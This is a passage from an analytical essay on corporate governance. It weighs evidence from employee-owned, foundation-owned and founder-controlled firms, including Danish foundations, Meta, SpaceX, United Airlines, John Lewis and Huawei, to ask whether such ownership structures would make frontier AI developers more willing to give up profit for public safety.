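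The finding does not seem peculiar to Uruguay. *What do we know about worker co-operatives?*, a review of research, concludes that worker co-operatives survive at least as long as other businesses. However, a company can survive without becoming very valuable. A co-operative that avoids risky expansion may last for decades, even though investors would have preferred faster growth with a higher chance of failure. Burdín's results and the claim by Faleye and colleagues that employee votes reduce market value can therefore both be right.

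### Separating votes from shares

Employees can influence a firm by voting for its directors or, without a vote, by taking part in decisions about their own work. *Worker Participation and Productivity in Labor-Managed and Participatory Capitalist Firms*, Doucouliagos's 1995 meta-analysis of 43 studies, finds that profit sharing, worker ownership and participation in decisions were all associated with higher productivity. Laws requiring codetermination, in which workers have a formal role in governing the firm, were associated with lower productivity. *Is Profit Sharing Productive?*, which combines 355 estimates from 56 studies, finds that profit sharing works better where employees take part in decisions.

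These results suggest that a financial stake is more useful when staff can act on what they know. They are weaker evidence about the effects of letting staff elect directors, because a firm can increase participation without changing who controls the board, for example by consulting its engineers before redesigning a machine. The negative result for codetermination laws may also reflect other differences between the firms the laws cover and those they exempt.

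German law offers a better way to study voting rights that don't depend on owning shares. Under one form of codetermination, described in NBER's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, the workforce elects a third of a company's supervisory board and shareholders elect the rest. The board appoints and can dismiss executives, and it makes major decisions. Employees get these seats whether or not they own shares in the company.

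In 1994 Germany abruptly ended the requirement for worker directors at new firms but kept it for existing ones. Equitable Growth's *Labor in the Boardroom* describes how Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used this change to study how worker directors affect wages, investment and profits. Similar firms founded shortly before and after the change would have different boards because of their founding dates, not because unusually profitable firms or those with unusually good staff relations had chosen worker directors. This deals with selection much more directly than adjusting for past profits, as long as founders did not time their plans around the reform.

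Worker directors with a third of the seats cannot win a vote that all the shareholders' directors oppose, but they can ask questions, see board papers and tell the other directors what is happening inside the firm. In related work based partly on interviews and surveys, Jäger and other co-authors concluded that worker representation helps information sharing more than it increases labour's power. At a frontier developer, a minority of employee-elected directors might similarly warn the board that a safety test had gone badly but be unable to stop the release.

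Griffin's proposal that employees should elect the board of an AI company would give them more control than workers had in most of these studies. The German workers had a third of the board seats, and employees in the typical company that Faleye and colleagues studied had about a tenth of the votes. Burdín's worker-managed firms were fully under employee control, but most started with six to 18 workers. Combining his findings on control with those of Faleye and colleagues on large companies involves a good deal of guesswork.

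### Harm to outsiders

O'Boyle and colleagues included only financial results, so a firm that increased its profits by dumping waste in a river would count as a success in their data. Their average correlation of 0.04 therefore does not show whether employee-owned firms pollute less, sell safer products or commit less misconduct. They suggest that employee ownership could also reduce fraud and encourage more ethical conduct, citing work by Bova, Dou and Hope on company disclosure, but leave these effects to future research.

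Financial risk is different from danger to the public, so the steadier profits that Faleye and colleagues found do not necessarily show safer behaviour. A chemical plant that leaks a little every day can have steady profits. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may have a bad quarter followed by a good one, and so appear riskier than a competitor that releases on schedule.

Burdín's results on survival could imply that employee ownership makes a firm either more or less likely to prevent harm. People who expect to stay at a firm for years have more to lose if a scandal destroys it, so they have a reason to prevent harm that others are likely to discover. They also have a reason to protect harmful work that provides their jobs. If making a product safe would mean closing a department of 20 people, a workforce that prefers pay cuts to layoffs may resist.

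Even if studies showed that employee ownership reduced pollution from factories, the finding might not apply to AI developers. Factory workers often live near the plant and breathe the same air as its neighbours, so protecting themselves also protects outsiders. The staff of an AI developer probably have no comparable reason to protect outsiders.

A direct test compares fines, injuries and product recalls at the same firms before and after employees gain votes, and at similar firms whose governance did not change. It also has to allow for differences in reporting, because employees with votes may feel safer speaking up. A firm could then record more incidents even if its products have become less dangerous.

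## Statistical studies of foundation-owned and founder-controlled firms

Most of the statistical evidence on trustee control comes from Denmark. Companies owned by industrial foundations there earn about as much as other companies, borrow less and last longer, though their longer lives partly reflect which companies end up with a foundation. Research on founder control, mostly in American companies with supervoting shares, suggests that investors pay extra for a founder's control when a company is newly listed and less for it as the company ages.

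### Profitability and growth

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report that industrial foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies. These foundations' directors usually choose their own successors and own no shares in the company. They receive fixed pay averaging about $13,600 a year, roughly a third of what directors of other listed companies get. On a simple economic view, they should run companies badly because they gain nothing from success and no outsider can vote them out.

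*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) examined the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations did slightly better than the rest. Between 1995 and 2002, the average return on equity, which is profit as a percentage of the shareholders' money, was 14.5% under foundations, 12.4% under families and 9.1% under dispersed investors. Between 2003 and 2008, it was 11.1% at 109 foundation-owned companies and 12.7% at all listed Danish companies. The differences were not statistically significant in any of the three periods, so foundation ownership probably did not reduce these companies' profits much.

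Hansmann and Thomsen give several reasons to be careful with the comparison. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish firms, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the figures, while foundations generally refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in. The results also vary with size, as small foundation-owned companies tend to be less profitable than their counterparts and large ones tend to be more profitable.

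A high return can also mean that a company is short of money to invest. Suppose capital costs 7% a year, and a company could put $100 million into a project that returns 15% and another $100 million into one that returns 9%. If it can afford only the better project, it earns $15 million and reports a return of 15%. If it can fund both, it earns $24 million but reports a return of only 12%.

Danish foundation-owned companies have grown more slowly than investor-owned listed companies. One possible reason, which *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) treats as a theoretical expectation, is that a company may have to ration its spending if it cannot raise money on the stock market. Slow growth is a bigger problem for a frontier AI developer than for a brewery.

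### Debt, managers and staff

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) makes the broadest comparison, between 394 Danish foundation-owned companies and about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012, excluding financial firms and very small ones. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and companies in general averaged 38, so a raw comparison would mostly have shown the difference between big and small firms. Thomsen and colleagues adjusted for assets, staff numbers, profits, industry and year, but did not pair each foundation-owned company with a similar one. They then repeated the comparison among large companies only, and again with companies in which a family held at least 5%.

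Foundation-owned companies relied less on debt, with equity funding 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies. After the adjustments, the gap was 11 percentage points against all companies, eight among large ones and six against family firms. A company with little debt can survive larger losses, which helps if it wants to delay a product.

Senior managers also left foundation-owned companies less often. With the number of managers held constant, a foundation-owned company lost about 0.07 fewer a year, or roughly one fewer every 14 years. This difference disappeared after a loss-making year. Foundations thus seem to replace managers less often than other owners do in good times and about as often in bad times, although the data did not distinguish dismissals from voluntary departures.

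Thomsen and colleagues measured the treatment of staff with an index built from changes in staff numbers, changes in average wages and job cuts. Foundation-owned companies scored almost the same as the others, with no significant difference in any comparison. These crude measures would miss better training or safer workplaces, but they don't support the idea that trustees are noticeably kinder employers than investors. Danish staff also make little use of their legal right to elect a third of a foundation's board. Hansmann and Thomsen found employee representatives at only 21% of foundations.

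Foundation-owned companies scored higher than companies in general on a similar index for investment, which covered research, capital spending and the life of a company's assets. They scored about the same as family firms but lower than other large companies, which are the most relevant comparison for an AI developer.

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped pay for this research. The results may well be right, but it would be useful for researchers with other funding to confirm them.

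### Why old foundations flatter the form

Thomsen and colleagues estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. Some of this gap would exist even if foundations did nothing to help companies survive, because a founder might typically set up a foundation 30 years after starting the business, and companies that fail before then never become foundation-owned.

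Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, 500 close within 30 years, and the founders of 100 survivors then hand their companies to foundations. A comparison of survival rates would count all 500 failures under ordinary ownership, because those companies closed before their founders could hand them to a foundation.

To account for early failures, Thomsen and colleagues looked separately at companies that had already reached the age of 30. By 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80% of the rest. This comparison still doesn't account for founders' choices. A founder whose company has a famous brand and little debt has more reason to preserve it through a foundation than one whose company is in decline, so the two groups may already have had very different prospects at 30. The sample also begins with companies that foundations still controlled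 in 2003, so a foundation whose company went bankrupt in 1995 would not appear in it.

The definition of survival favours foundations too. Thomsen and colleagues counted a company as lost if it closed or merged into another company, so a foundation that turns down every offer will have a good survival record, whether or not selling would have been wiser. In any given year, foundation-owned companies had about 36% lower odds of closing or being absorbed than comparable companies, but their odds were not significantly lower than those of family firms.

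Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that the founders' choices explain much of the profitability. The median company in their sample had been under a foundation for more than 50 years, and they think its initial advantages should have worn off by then. This is reasonable for profits, though a strong brand can last a long time.

From 1988, Danish law allowed savings associations to become companies controlled by foundations, which in these cases had not been created by a successful founder. Of the 17 associations that converted, only six survived to 2009, and critics blamed some of the failures on foundation directors who had not supervised the banks properly. Banks everywhere were in trouble by 2009, so this is not a clean test of foundation control. But the law had required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

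### Managerial distance

Foundation-owned companies differ widely in profitability, and Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, looked for the reason in how far the foundation's board stands apart from the company. They call this managerial distance. Some foundations have the same directors as the company and no office of their own. Others have separate directors, staff and premises, and own several businesses. In the 2018 version of the work, which covers 110 companies from 2003 to 2008, a foundation gets one point for each of these features:

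- No more than two people sit on both boards.
- Private investors own some of the company's shares.
- Some of the company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter includes a general charitable purpose.

The highest possible score is five because Hansmann and Thomsen treated private and listed outside shares as alternatives. They measured performance by return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything the company owns.

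| Score | Average return on assets | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 37% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 5% |

After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point on their six-feature score was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average company earned 5%. None of the six features had a clear effect of its own when tested together, and they put more trust in the total score than in any single feature.

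Returns were highest, at 9.4%, where the company's directors and executives held some of the foundation's board seats but no more than a quarter, usually one or two. The average return was 3.5% with no overlap and 4.0% with complete overlap. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that one or two shared directors keep the foundation informed without letting the company's managers dominate it.

More distant foundations also seem to have been more likely to replace the chief executive. Each extra point of distance multiplied the odds of a change by about 1.6, which would raise the chance in a typical year from 6.5% to about 10%. The effect was stronger when profits were low.

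Higher profits could lead to higher scores rather than the reverse, because a profitable company can more easily list its shares or pay for a separate office. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this by calculating scores for 1998. These predicted returns in 2003–2008 about as well as the later scores did, and companies that were more profitable in 1998 had slightly lower scores afterwards. This is evidence against the simplest version of reverse causation, though one year's profits are a noisy measure.

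The effect almost vanished under a stricter method that compares each company only with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between companies. This is weak evidence that there is no effect, because the scores hardly changed over the five years. However, the main result does depend on comparing different companies, which may differ in ways nobody recorded. High scores were also rare, with fours and fives making up 13% of the observations, equivalent to about 14 companies.

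Hansmann and Thomsen think distance works by making foundation directors feel and act like owners, and they call such directors "virtual owners". The owners they have in mind want the company to make money. If distance makes an AI developer's trustees attend more closely to profit, it may not make them more willing to give up profit for safety. The finding about shared directors probably applies better to AI developers, because trustees need to know what is happening inside the company whatever their goal is.

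*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable but depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". The Danish savings banks are an example of how foundation ownership can fail without it.

### Supervoting shares and company value

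A founder with supervoting shares is as hard to remove as a foundation's directors, but she also has money in the company. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) used American companies with two classes of shares to separate the effects of votes and money. In an ordinary company the two rise together, so a researcher can't tell which affects performance. With two classes, two founders might each have 60% of the votes while one has 40% of the capital and the other has 10%.

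Gompers and colleagues found that a company's market value, relative to its assets, was higher when insiders owned more of the capital and lower when they held more of the votes. This fits the earlier example of the bakery founder, who pays only a tenth of the cost of her pet projects. Weaker companies may choose supervoting shares, so the researchers also tried to account for this by using features that predict whether a company has two share classes but should not themselves affect its value. The estimates were similar but less certain.

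*Incentives vs. Control* (2004) linked greater insider voting power to slower sales growth and less investment, and suggested that managers who are secure in their positions work less hard. Founder-controlled AI developers don't closely fit that pattern. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Outside investors in such a company have more reason to worry about overspending than about complacent managers.

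*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared companies that had two share classes with similar companies that had one. Those with two classes had higher valuations on average when they first listed, but the advantage had disappeared by about six to nine years after listing.

A founder's vision may be worth most early on, before competitors have caught up and while the company still depends on her. But the early premium may also reflect bargaining power, because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control. In that case supervoting shares would not have caused the premium, and it might have disappeared only because exceptional companies become more ordinary with time. Results also vary a lot around the average, so it is a poor guide to any one founder.

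### Should founder control expire?

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that founder control should have an end date. The best person to lead a company at 30 may not be the best at 60, and a founder's heirs may never have been the best choice. A founder also tends to sell shares over the years while keeping most of her votes, so she bears a shrinking share of the losses from her own mistakes. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS in his nineties while people close to him fought in court over his mental capacity.

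Bebchuk and Kastiel do not expect founders to give up control voluntarily when it stops being useful to the company. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company worth $100 billion, and moving to one vote per share would raise its value by $10 billion. Her stake would gain $1 billion. If being in charge is worth $2 billion to her, she will refuse, and the other shareholders will miss out on $9 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that supervoting rights lapse after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them.

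The best reply comes from Goshen and Hamdani (2016), who argue in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* that a founder may have a plan whose value she cannot prove to anyone else. Investors who could remove her would do so when the plan looked like a failure, perhaps just before it succeeded. Fisch and Solomon (2019), in *The Problem of Sunsets*, add that any fixed date for ending a founder's control is arbitrary, and that she may act badly to protect herself as it approaches.

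This reply has some force if the founder plans to hold back a dangerous model, because the evidence of danger may be technical or secret, and shareholders would see only the lost revenue. But the argument applies equally to careful and reckless founders. An expiry date would shift voting control from the founder to investors, who have their own reasons to favour an early release. Bebchuk and Kastiel make a good case that perpetual control is bad for shareholders, but whether ending it would make the public safer depends on the founder.

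### Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta

Anthropic's Founder LLC combines the votes of seven people, but at Meta a single founder holds a majority of the votes. Each Class A share in Meta has one vote and each Class B share has ten, according to the shareholder advocacy group Open MIC. Meta (2026) reported that about 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares were represented at its annual meeting that May, together carrying 92.19% of all votes. These figures imply that the Class B shares carry about 61% of the votes and, if nearly all of them were represented, make up only about 13.5% of the company's shares.

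A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts Zuckerberg's voting power at more than 61%, and another PRI version puts his economic stake at 14%. Both figures are consistent with the filing if he holds almost all the Class B shares. Open MIC reports that he holds 90% of them, which would still give him about 55% of all votes.

Meta's directors can dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he has enough votes to replace them. Other shareholders can do little more than object. If 80% of their votes supported a proposal that he opposed, it would receive only about 31% of all votes. Outside investors submitted several proposals at the 2026 meeting, and Barchart (2026) reported that all of them failed.

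In July 2024, Meta let people download the weights of Llama 3.1, its most capable model at the time. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open release was safer than the alternatives. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. He may have been right both times, but a company cannot recall weights that people have already copied, and Meta's other shareholders did not have the votes to stop the release.

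### Elon Musk's control of SpaceX and xAI

Musk's position is stronger than Zuckerberg's. According to investingLive (2026), SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing showed that he owned 12.3% of its Class A shares and 93.6% of its Class B shares, giving him 85.1% of the votes. Each Class B share has ten votes, so those figures imply that he owned about half of all the shares in the two classes. Fortune (2026) describes a letter from the overseers of several funds that gave lower figures of 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes, which would still be a comfortable voting majority.

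Musk owns a much larger share of SpaceX's capital than Zuckerberg does of Meta's. The findings of Gompers and colleagues suggest that this should make him more careful with the company's money, but it does not make him easier to remove. Only the Class B shareholders, voting separately, can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, so he would have to vote for his own removal. The Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the directors, under the terms in SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*.

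Issuing more Class A shares to the public would reduce Musk's percentage of the overall vote but would not affect the separate Class B vote. SpaceX's directors therefore could not dismiss him the way OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023. SpaceX also planned to use the controlled-company exemption from the stock exchange's requirement that most directors be independent.

Musk's record on the pace of AI development shows how much can depend on one person's judgment. In March 2023 he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month, and it released its first model in November. Musk might reasonably say that a pause only makes sense if everyone joins it. Axios reported that by 2026 SpaceX had a contract to supply computing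 power to Anthropic, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. SpaceX's total revenue in 2025 was $18.67 billion. SpaceX now has a large financial interest in the continued growth of two frontier developers, and no other shareholder can overrule Musk about either.

### Costs that fall on the public

The closest this research comes to measuring public benefit is a comparison of environmental, social and governance ratings. In IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, one of the researchers reports that, in a study of companies in 28 countries, foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than others. These ratings depend heavily on a company's policies and disclosures, so a better score does not necessarily mean that the company caused less harm. They also cover many subjects, so a company could do well on carbon emissions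 and staff diversity while selling something dangerous.

None of these studies examined decisions in which a company's owners had to choose between profit and serious harm to strangers. The Danish foundations seldom had to, because their charters usually put the company first. Hansmann and Thomsen quote a typical charter, from the paint maker Hempel, which requires the foundation to secure the company's continuation and development and then support good causes from its profits. Directors who follow that charter will produce the long survival and steady returns that the statistics show. The trustees of an AI developer may instead have to reduce the company's profits, or even endanger its survival, to protect people outside it.

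The studies of founder control measure what shareholders gain and lose. In the earlier example of a delayed release, the company gave up $50 billion of its value to prevent $100 billion of expected harm. Under Gompers and colleagues' method, a founder's decision to do this would count as a 5% loss in the company's value, the same as if he had spent the $50 billion on himself.

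## Histories of employee-owned companies

Averages across many firms are of little use for understanding what employee owners do when their pay, their jobs and the value of their shares conflict. Plywood workers in the American Pacific Northwest cut their own pay to keep their jobs, though some later sold their mills for large gains. At United Airlines, employees held most of the shares, but their unions still pressed for raises as the airline began to lose money. John Lewis and Huawei both call themselves employee-owned, but their staff do not hold the shares directly.

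### The plywood co-operatives

Two sawmill workers founded the first plywood co-operative, the Olympia Veneer Company, in Washington state in 1921. Its by-laws required every employee to own a share and barred anyone from owning more than one, as Perkins (1969) recounts in *Plywood in Retrospect*. A share cost $500, later $1,000, and people without the cash could work off the price by helping to build the mill. The president and the floor sweeper earned the same wage.

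Other groups copied Olympia. By the 1950s, the co-operatives made between a fifth and a quarter of the region's softwood plywood, according to *Worker Cooperatives* (Pencavel, 2018). Each member had one vote, however many shares he held, and the members elected a board from among themselves. The board hired a general manager, who often owned no share. *Participation and Productivity* (Craig and Pencavel, 1995) quotes one manager who stayed on after his mill became an ordinary company and was glad to be rid of his "250 bosses".

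Plywood prices rose and fell with construction, so the members regularly had to choose between cutting pay and cutting jobs. In *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, Craig and Pencavel (1992) compared co-operatives with ordinary mills in the same state between 1968 and 1986. Their estimates imply the following changes when plywood prices fell by 10% and log prices stayed the same.

| | Co-operatives | Unionised mills |
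|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | −9.4% | −1.9% |
| Number of workers | −0.3% | −7.0% |
| Annual hours per worker | +0.1% | −3.7% |
| Output | −9.1% | −18.2% |

The co-operatives absorbed almost all of the loss by cutting pay, while the unionised mills absorbed most of it by cutting jobs and hours. Equal pay and similar jobs probably made the co-operatives' pay cuts easier to agree on, as Hansmann would expect. The co-operatives also seem to have worked well. Pencavel estimates that they produced about 13.5% more than unionised mills would have from the same labour, logs and machines, with one or two supervisors per shift compared with six or seven at ordinary mills.

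The protection mainly covered members. Nearly all the mills also hired people who owned no share and had no vote. Peninsula Plywood, another Washington co-operative, laid off one such worker, Donald Johnson, in the slump of December 1960. His father, a member, retired so that Johnson could buy his share, and Johnson was back at work by February. He told Love (2001), in *From PenPly to K Ply*, that the difference was "steady work and better wages".

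Craig and Pencavel cite a survey which found that the co-operatives were the most dangerous workplaces in the industry, even though the members owned the mills. Another researcher attributed part of the gap to members being more willing to report accidents, but he still concluded that safety was a very low priority for them. The survey's author suspected that safety inspectors spent less time at the co-operatives because they assumed that worker-owners would look after themselves. If members voted for boards that neglected the members' own safety, it would be optimistic to assume that employee owners will take better care of other people.

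Success also reduced the number of owners. Some of Olympia's founders wanted their money back within a year, so the company bought their shares and hired employees to replace them, and it continued to do this as members left. By 1941, Perkins reports, a share was worth more than $22,000, and the seventy or so remaining shareholders each had eight. When the last 69 sold the business to U.S. Plywood in the mid-1950s, only a few of the people working there were owners. Ben-Ner and Miyazaki modelled a similar gradual change into an ordinary firm.

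Peninsula Plywood stayed closer to the original idea, with 252 working shares still outstanding in 1971, but the outcome was the same. Its shares cost $1,000 each in 1941, and one founder sold his car and borrowed money to buy his. Thirty years later they were worth about a hundred times as much. The company owned a lot of timber, which had become far more profitable to export as logs than to turn into plywood. Its board sold the firm to ITT Rayonier, a large corporation, against the wishes of many members. Few young mill workers could have paid a six-figure sum for a share, and Love writes that most of the original shareholders saw the offer as their best chance to cash out.

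Most of the industry's decline in the region came from timber shortages, tighter logging restrictions and production moving to the South, which had little to do with governance. Craig and Pencavel found no material difference between the failure rates of co-operatives and ordinary mills. Gunn (1992), in *Plywood Co-operatives in the United States*, adds that members found it hard to keep investing while their incomes were falling, which may have hurt the co-operatives more than mills with outside money. A researcher surveyed 24 co-operatives in 1964, and Pencavel (2014), in *The Labor Supply of Self-Employed Workers*, could confirm that only one of them, in Washington state, was still running.

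The main finding is that employee owners will give up a good deal of income for something they all want, at least when they have similar jobs and equal pay. A frontier developer's staff could in principle take a pay cut to cover the cost of a delayed release, and they could afford it better than mill workers. But the members of the plywood cooperatives kept everything they saved by cutting their own pay. At a company that outsiders mostly own, most of the saving would go to the investors, and the best-paid researchers could avoid the cut by joining a competitor.

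The sales at Olympia and Peninsula are less applicable to companies with listed shares, where employees can sell whenever the rules allow, without first finding a buyer for the whole company. Those employees are more likely to lose their votes gradually, as individuals sell.

### United Airlines

In July 1994, pilots, machinists and non-union staff at United Airlines acquired 55% of the company through an ESOP, in exchange for wage concessions that CBS News valued at $4.8 billion. According to *United Airlines* (1999), the pay cuts lasted until 2000 and were roughly 12% to 15% for pilots and machinists and 8.25% for non-union staff. These employees also received guarantees against layoffs. The flight attendants did not take part, and the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2002) reports that this created factions among the staff from the start.

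United's employees owned a majority of the shares but had only three seats on a board of about a dozen, according to NCEO's *United Airlines, ESOPs, and Employee Ownership*. Their representatives could veto some important decisions, but managers assured the other shareholders that the unions would not run the airline, as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Before the deal closed, Hansmann told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that it was mainly a way to renegotiate labour contracts, and that control could later become a critical and divisive issue.

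The arrangement looked successful for a few years. By 1998 United had become one of the most profitable American airlines, according to Aviation Strategy's *United and the spirit of employee-ownership* (1998). The employees also used their vetoes to stop a merger with US Airways in 1995, and when the chief executive, Gerald Greenwald, retired in 1999, the unions blocked his chosen successor, according to FlightGlobal. Under union pressure, the board appointed James Goodwin instead.

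When the pay cuts expired, first the pilots and then the machinists demanded large raises. NCEO writes that United gave in to both even though it was starting to lose money. A union could gain from a raise that weakened the company because its members bore only part of the loss as shareholders. Suppose the pilots held a quarter of the shares and won a raise of $100 million. The airline would be $100 million poorer, but the pilots' shares would bear only $25 million of that, leaving them $75 million ahead. The machinists could make the same calculation, and neither union was accountable to the flight attendants, who owned nothing through the plan.

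United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002. The following March, the ESOP's trustee, a bank, sold enough shares to bring the employees' stake below 20%, which ended the plan and the unions' vetoes under the terms of the original deal. FlightGlobal noted that the unions hardly protested, since their shares were by then worth a fraction of their original value.

Many analysts blamed union control for the bankruptcy. NCEO, which favours employee ownership, stresses the weak economy and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which badly damaged most of the industry. Both explanations are probably partly right, because higher wages left United less able to survive a collapse in travel. But its pilots had gone on strike for 29 days in 1985, long before the ESOP, so United might have granted similar raises without it. United was also unusual among employee-owned companies. The Christian Science Monitor's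 *Merits of Employee Ownership Tested at United* cites an estimate that only 3% of employee ownership arrangements involve such wage concessions.

United is good evidence that a majority stake does not make separate groups of staff act as one owner. Staff at a frontier developer would be divided differently. Pay would matter less, because their shares can be worth many times their salaries. If employees own 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price costs them $1 billion, far more than they could hope to win in most pay disputes. The sharper split may be between early employees with fortunes in shares and recent hires, who have little to lose from a delay.

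United's vetoes are more directly relevant to AI developers. Its unions held at most a quarter of the board seats, but they could stop a merger and keep a candidate from becoming chief executive. A few employee directors with a veto over the release of a model might have more effect on safety than a larger number with only ordinary votes. United's employees also lost their vetoes when their stake fell below a fixed level. If a developer tied its employees' powers to the size of their stake, they would lose those powers as they sold shares, perhaps for reasons unrelated to governance, such as buying a house.

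### The John Lewis Partnership

Employees of John Lewis, a British retailer with department stores and supermarkets, have no shares of their own, so they cannot sell out as the plywood workers did. The founder's son, John Spedan Lewis, gave the business away in two stages. In 1929 he transferred shares to trustees, who were to distribute the profits among the staff. In 1950 he handed over his remaining shares and ultimate control to a trust company, according to the John Lewis Partnership (2025). The trust company holds the shares for the benefit of all the retailer's employees, whom the firm calls partners and who can receive a bonus out of profits.

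The trust company has five directors: the chairman, the deputy chairman and three trustees elected by a staff council (John Lewis Partnership, *How We Share Power*, 2022). The chairman appoints the deputy and chooses the next chairman, because Spedan Lewis thought this would best preserve the firm's future. These powers give the chairman unusual influence for the head of a company that in effect belongs to its staff. However, the three elected trustees outnumber the chairman and the deputy on the trust company's board.

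The council has about 60 members and votes twice a year on the chairman's leadership. To remove a chairman, it would need to pass a separate resolution on the partnership's constitution, the written rules that divide power between the council, the chairman and the board. Personnel Today called this the most extreme outcome available. Staff can still use an ordinary vote to embarrass a chairman in public. They also have a magazine, run separately from management, that prints their criticisms of the firm.

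In 2023 the chairman of John Lewis, Sharon White, was exploring the sale of a minority stake to raise between £1 billion and £2 billion. The company had made a large loss and paid no bonus, and a staff survey in March found that 85% were not confident that it could deliver its strategy. Retail Gazette's *John Lewis Partnership trustees could block dilution plans* (2023) reports that the sale would have required a change to the constitution, which the trustees would have had to agree to before the council voted on it.

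In two votes that May, the council backed White to continue but refused to support the firm's performance over the past year, The Grocer reported. White told the meeting that John Lewis would always be employee-owned. But according to the BBC's *John Lewis will always be owned by staff, says boss*, she accepted that the board could consider outside investment if the partnership could not fund its own plans, as long as the investment respected the original trust settlement and had the council's support. A minority stake might have met those conditions.

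John Lewis shows that a trust can make an employee-owned company very hard to sell, and that an elected council can discipline a chairman without removing her. But this structure also makes raising capital slow and contentious. John Lewis was considering raising at most £2 billion, a small fraction of what Anthropic raised when it listed. No frontier developer could follow the John Lewis model and finance itself from retained profits. It would also be hard to recruit researchers with a bonus and a stake they can never sell when rivals offer them valuable shares.

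A developer could copy John Lewis's council without the rest of its ownership model. A trust could hold a block of votes for all employees, with no claim on profits, while staff held ordinary shares they could sell. The trust's votes would not shrink as employees sold their shares, and a new recruit would have as much say in electing the council as a founder. However, the trustees' duty would need to change. John Lewis's trustees hold the shares for the staff, so they have good reason to block a sale that would harm staff, but no similar duty to block a product that would harm other people.

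### Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, resembles an AI developer more than a retailer or a plywood mill does, because it relies on engineers and rewards staff with a share of its profits. According to ChinaFile's *Who Owns Huawei?*, it has long described itself as "a private company wholly owned by its employees". On paper, its owner is a holding company, in which the founder, Ren Zhengfei, has a stake of about 1% and a trade union committee has the other 99%.

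Huawei's employees hold what the company calls virtual shares. In *Who Owns Huawei?*, Balding and Clarke (2019) argue that these are only contracts to share in profits. The registered shareholder is the union committee, and members of a Chinese trade union have no right to the union's assets. Balding and Clarke also could not find out who sat on the committee or how Huawei chose them. They therefore concluded that employees did not control the company, but did not establish who did.

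Balding and Clarke's other conclusion, which attracted more attention, was that Huawei might count as effectively state-owned if its trade union committee really owned its stake and worked as Chinese unions generally do. Trade unions in China are public bodies under the leadership of the Communist Party. Balding and Clarke could not see how the committee worked, so both conditions were assumptions. Their argument that employees do not control Huawei does not depend on either assumption.

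Huawei called a press conference to rebut the paper, Li reported for the South China Morning Post. The company denied that the state owned it and maintained that its employees controlled it through their virtual shares, according to The New Economy's *Huawei denies claims it is owned by the Chinese Government*. But Jiang Xisheng, a senior Huawei official, acknowledged in 2019 that the employees were not registered as shareholders and did not hold the shares directly, which he said was why the shares were called virtual.

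Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?* discusses a paper that defends Huawei's position more carefully. The paper argues that the committee holds the shares on the employees' behalf, and cites an opinion of China's Supreme People's Court that a registered shareholder is not necessarily the real one. Pekingnology's *Prof. Balding has (apparently) responded to this newsletter on Huawei* attributes a reply to Balding. According to that reply, employees have claimed in court to be real shareholders, Huawei has argued that they were not, and the courts have regularly agreed with Huawei.

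If that account of the court rulings is right, it is the best evidence in the dispute. Huawei said publicly that its employees owned it, but opposed employees who tried to rely on that ownership. This suggests that an employee who disliked a decision could not have used her virtual shares to overturn it. It does not prove that the state controls Huawei, and Ren or other senior managers may well have had more practical influence than the union committee.

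The lesson about profit rights applies almost fully to AI developers, which can pay engineers enormous sums through units that rise with the company's value without giving them any say in who runs it. Real shares also give employees no say if the managers appoint the person who votes them. Whether an employee has any control depends on who votes her shares, who appoints that person, and whether a court would enforce those arrangements.

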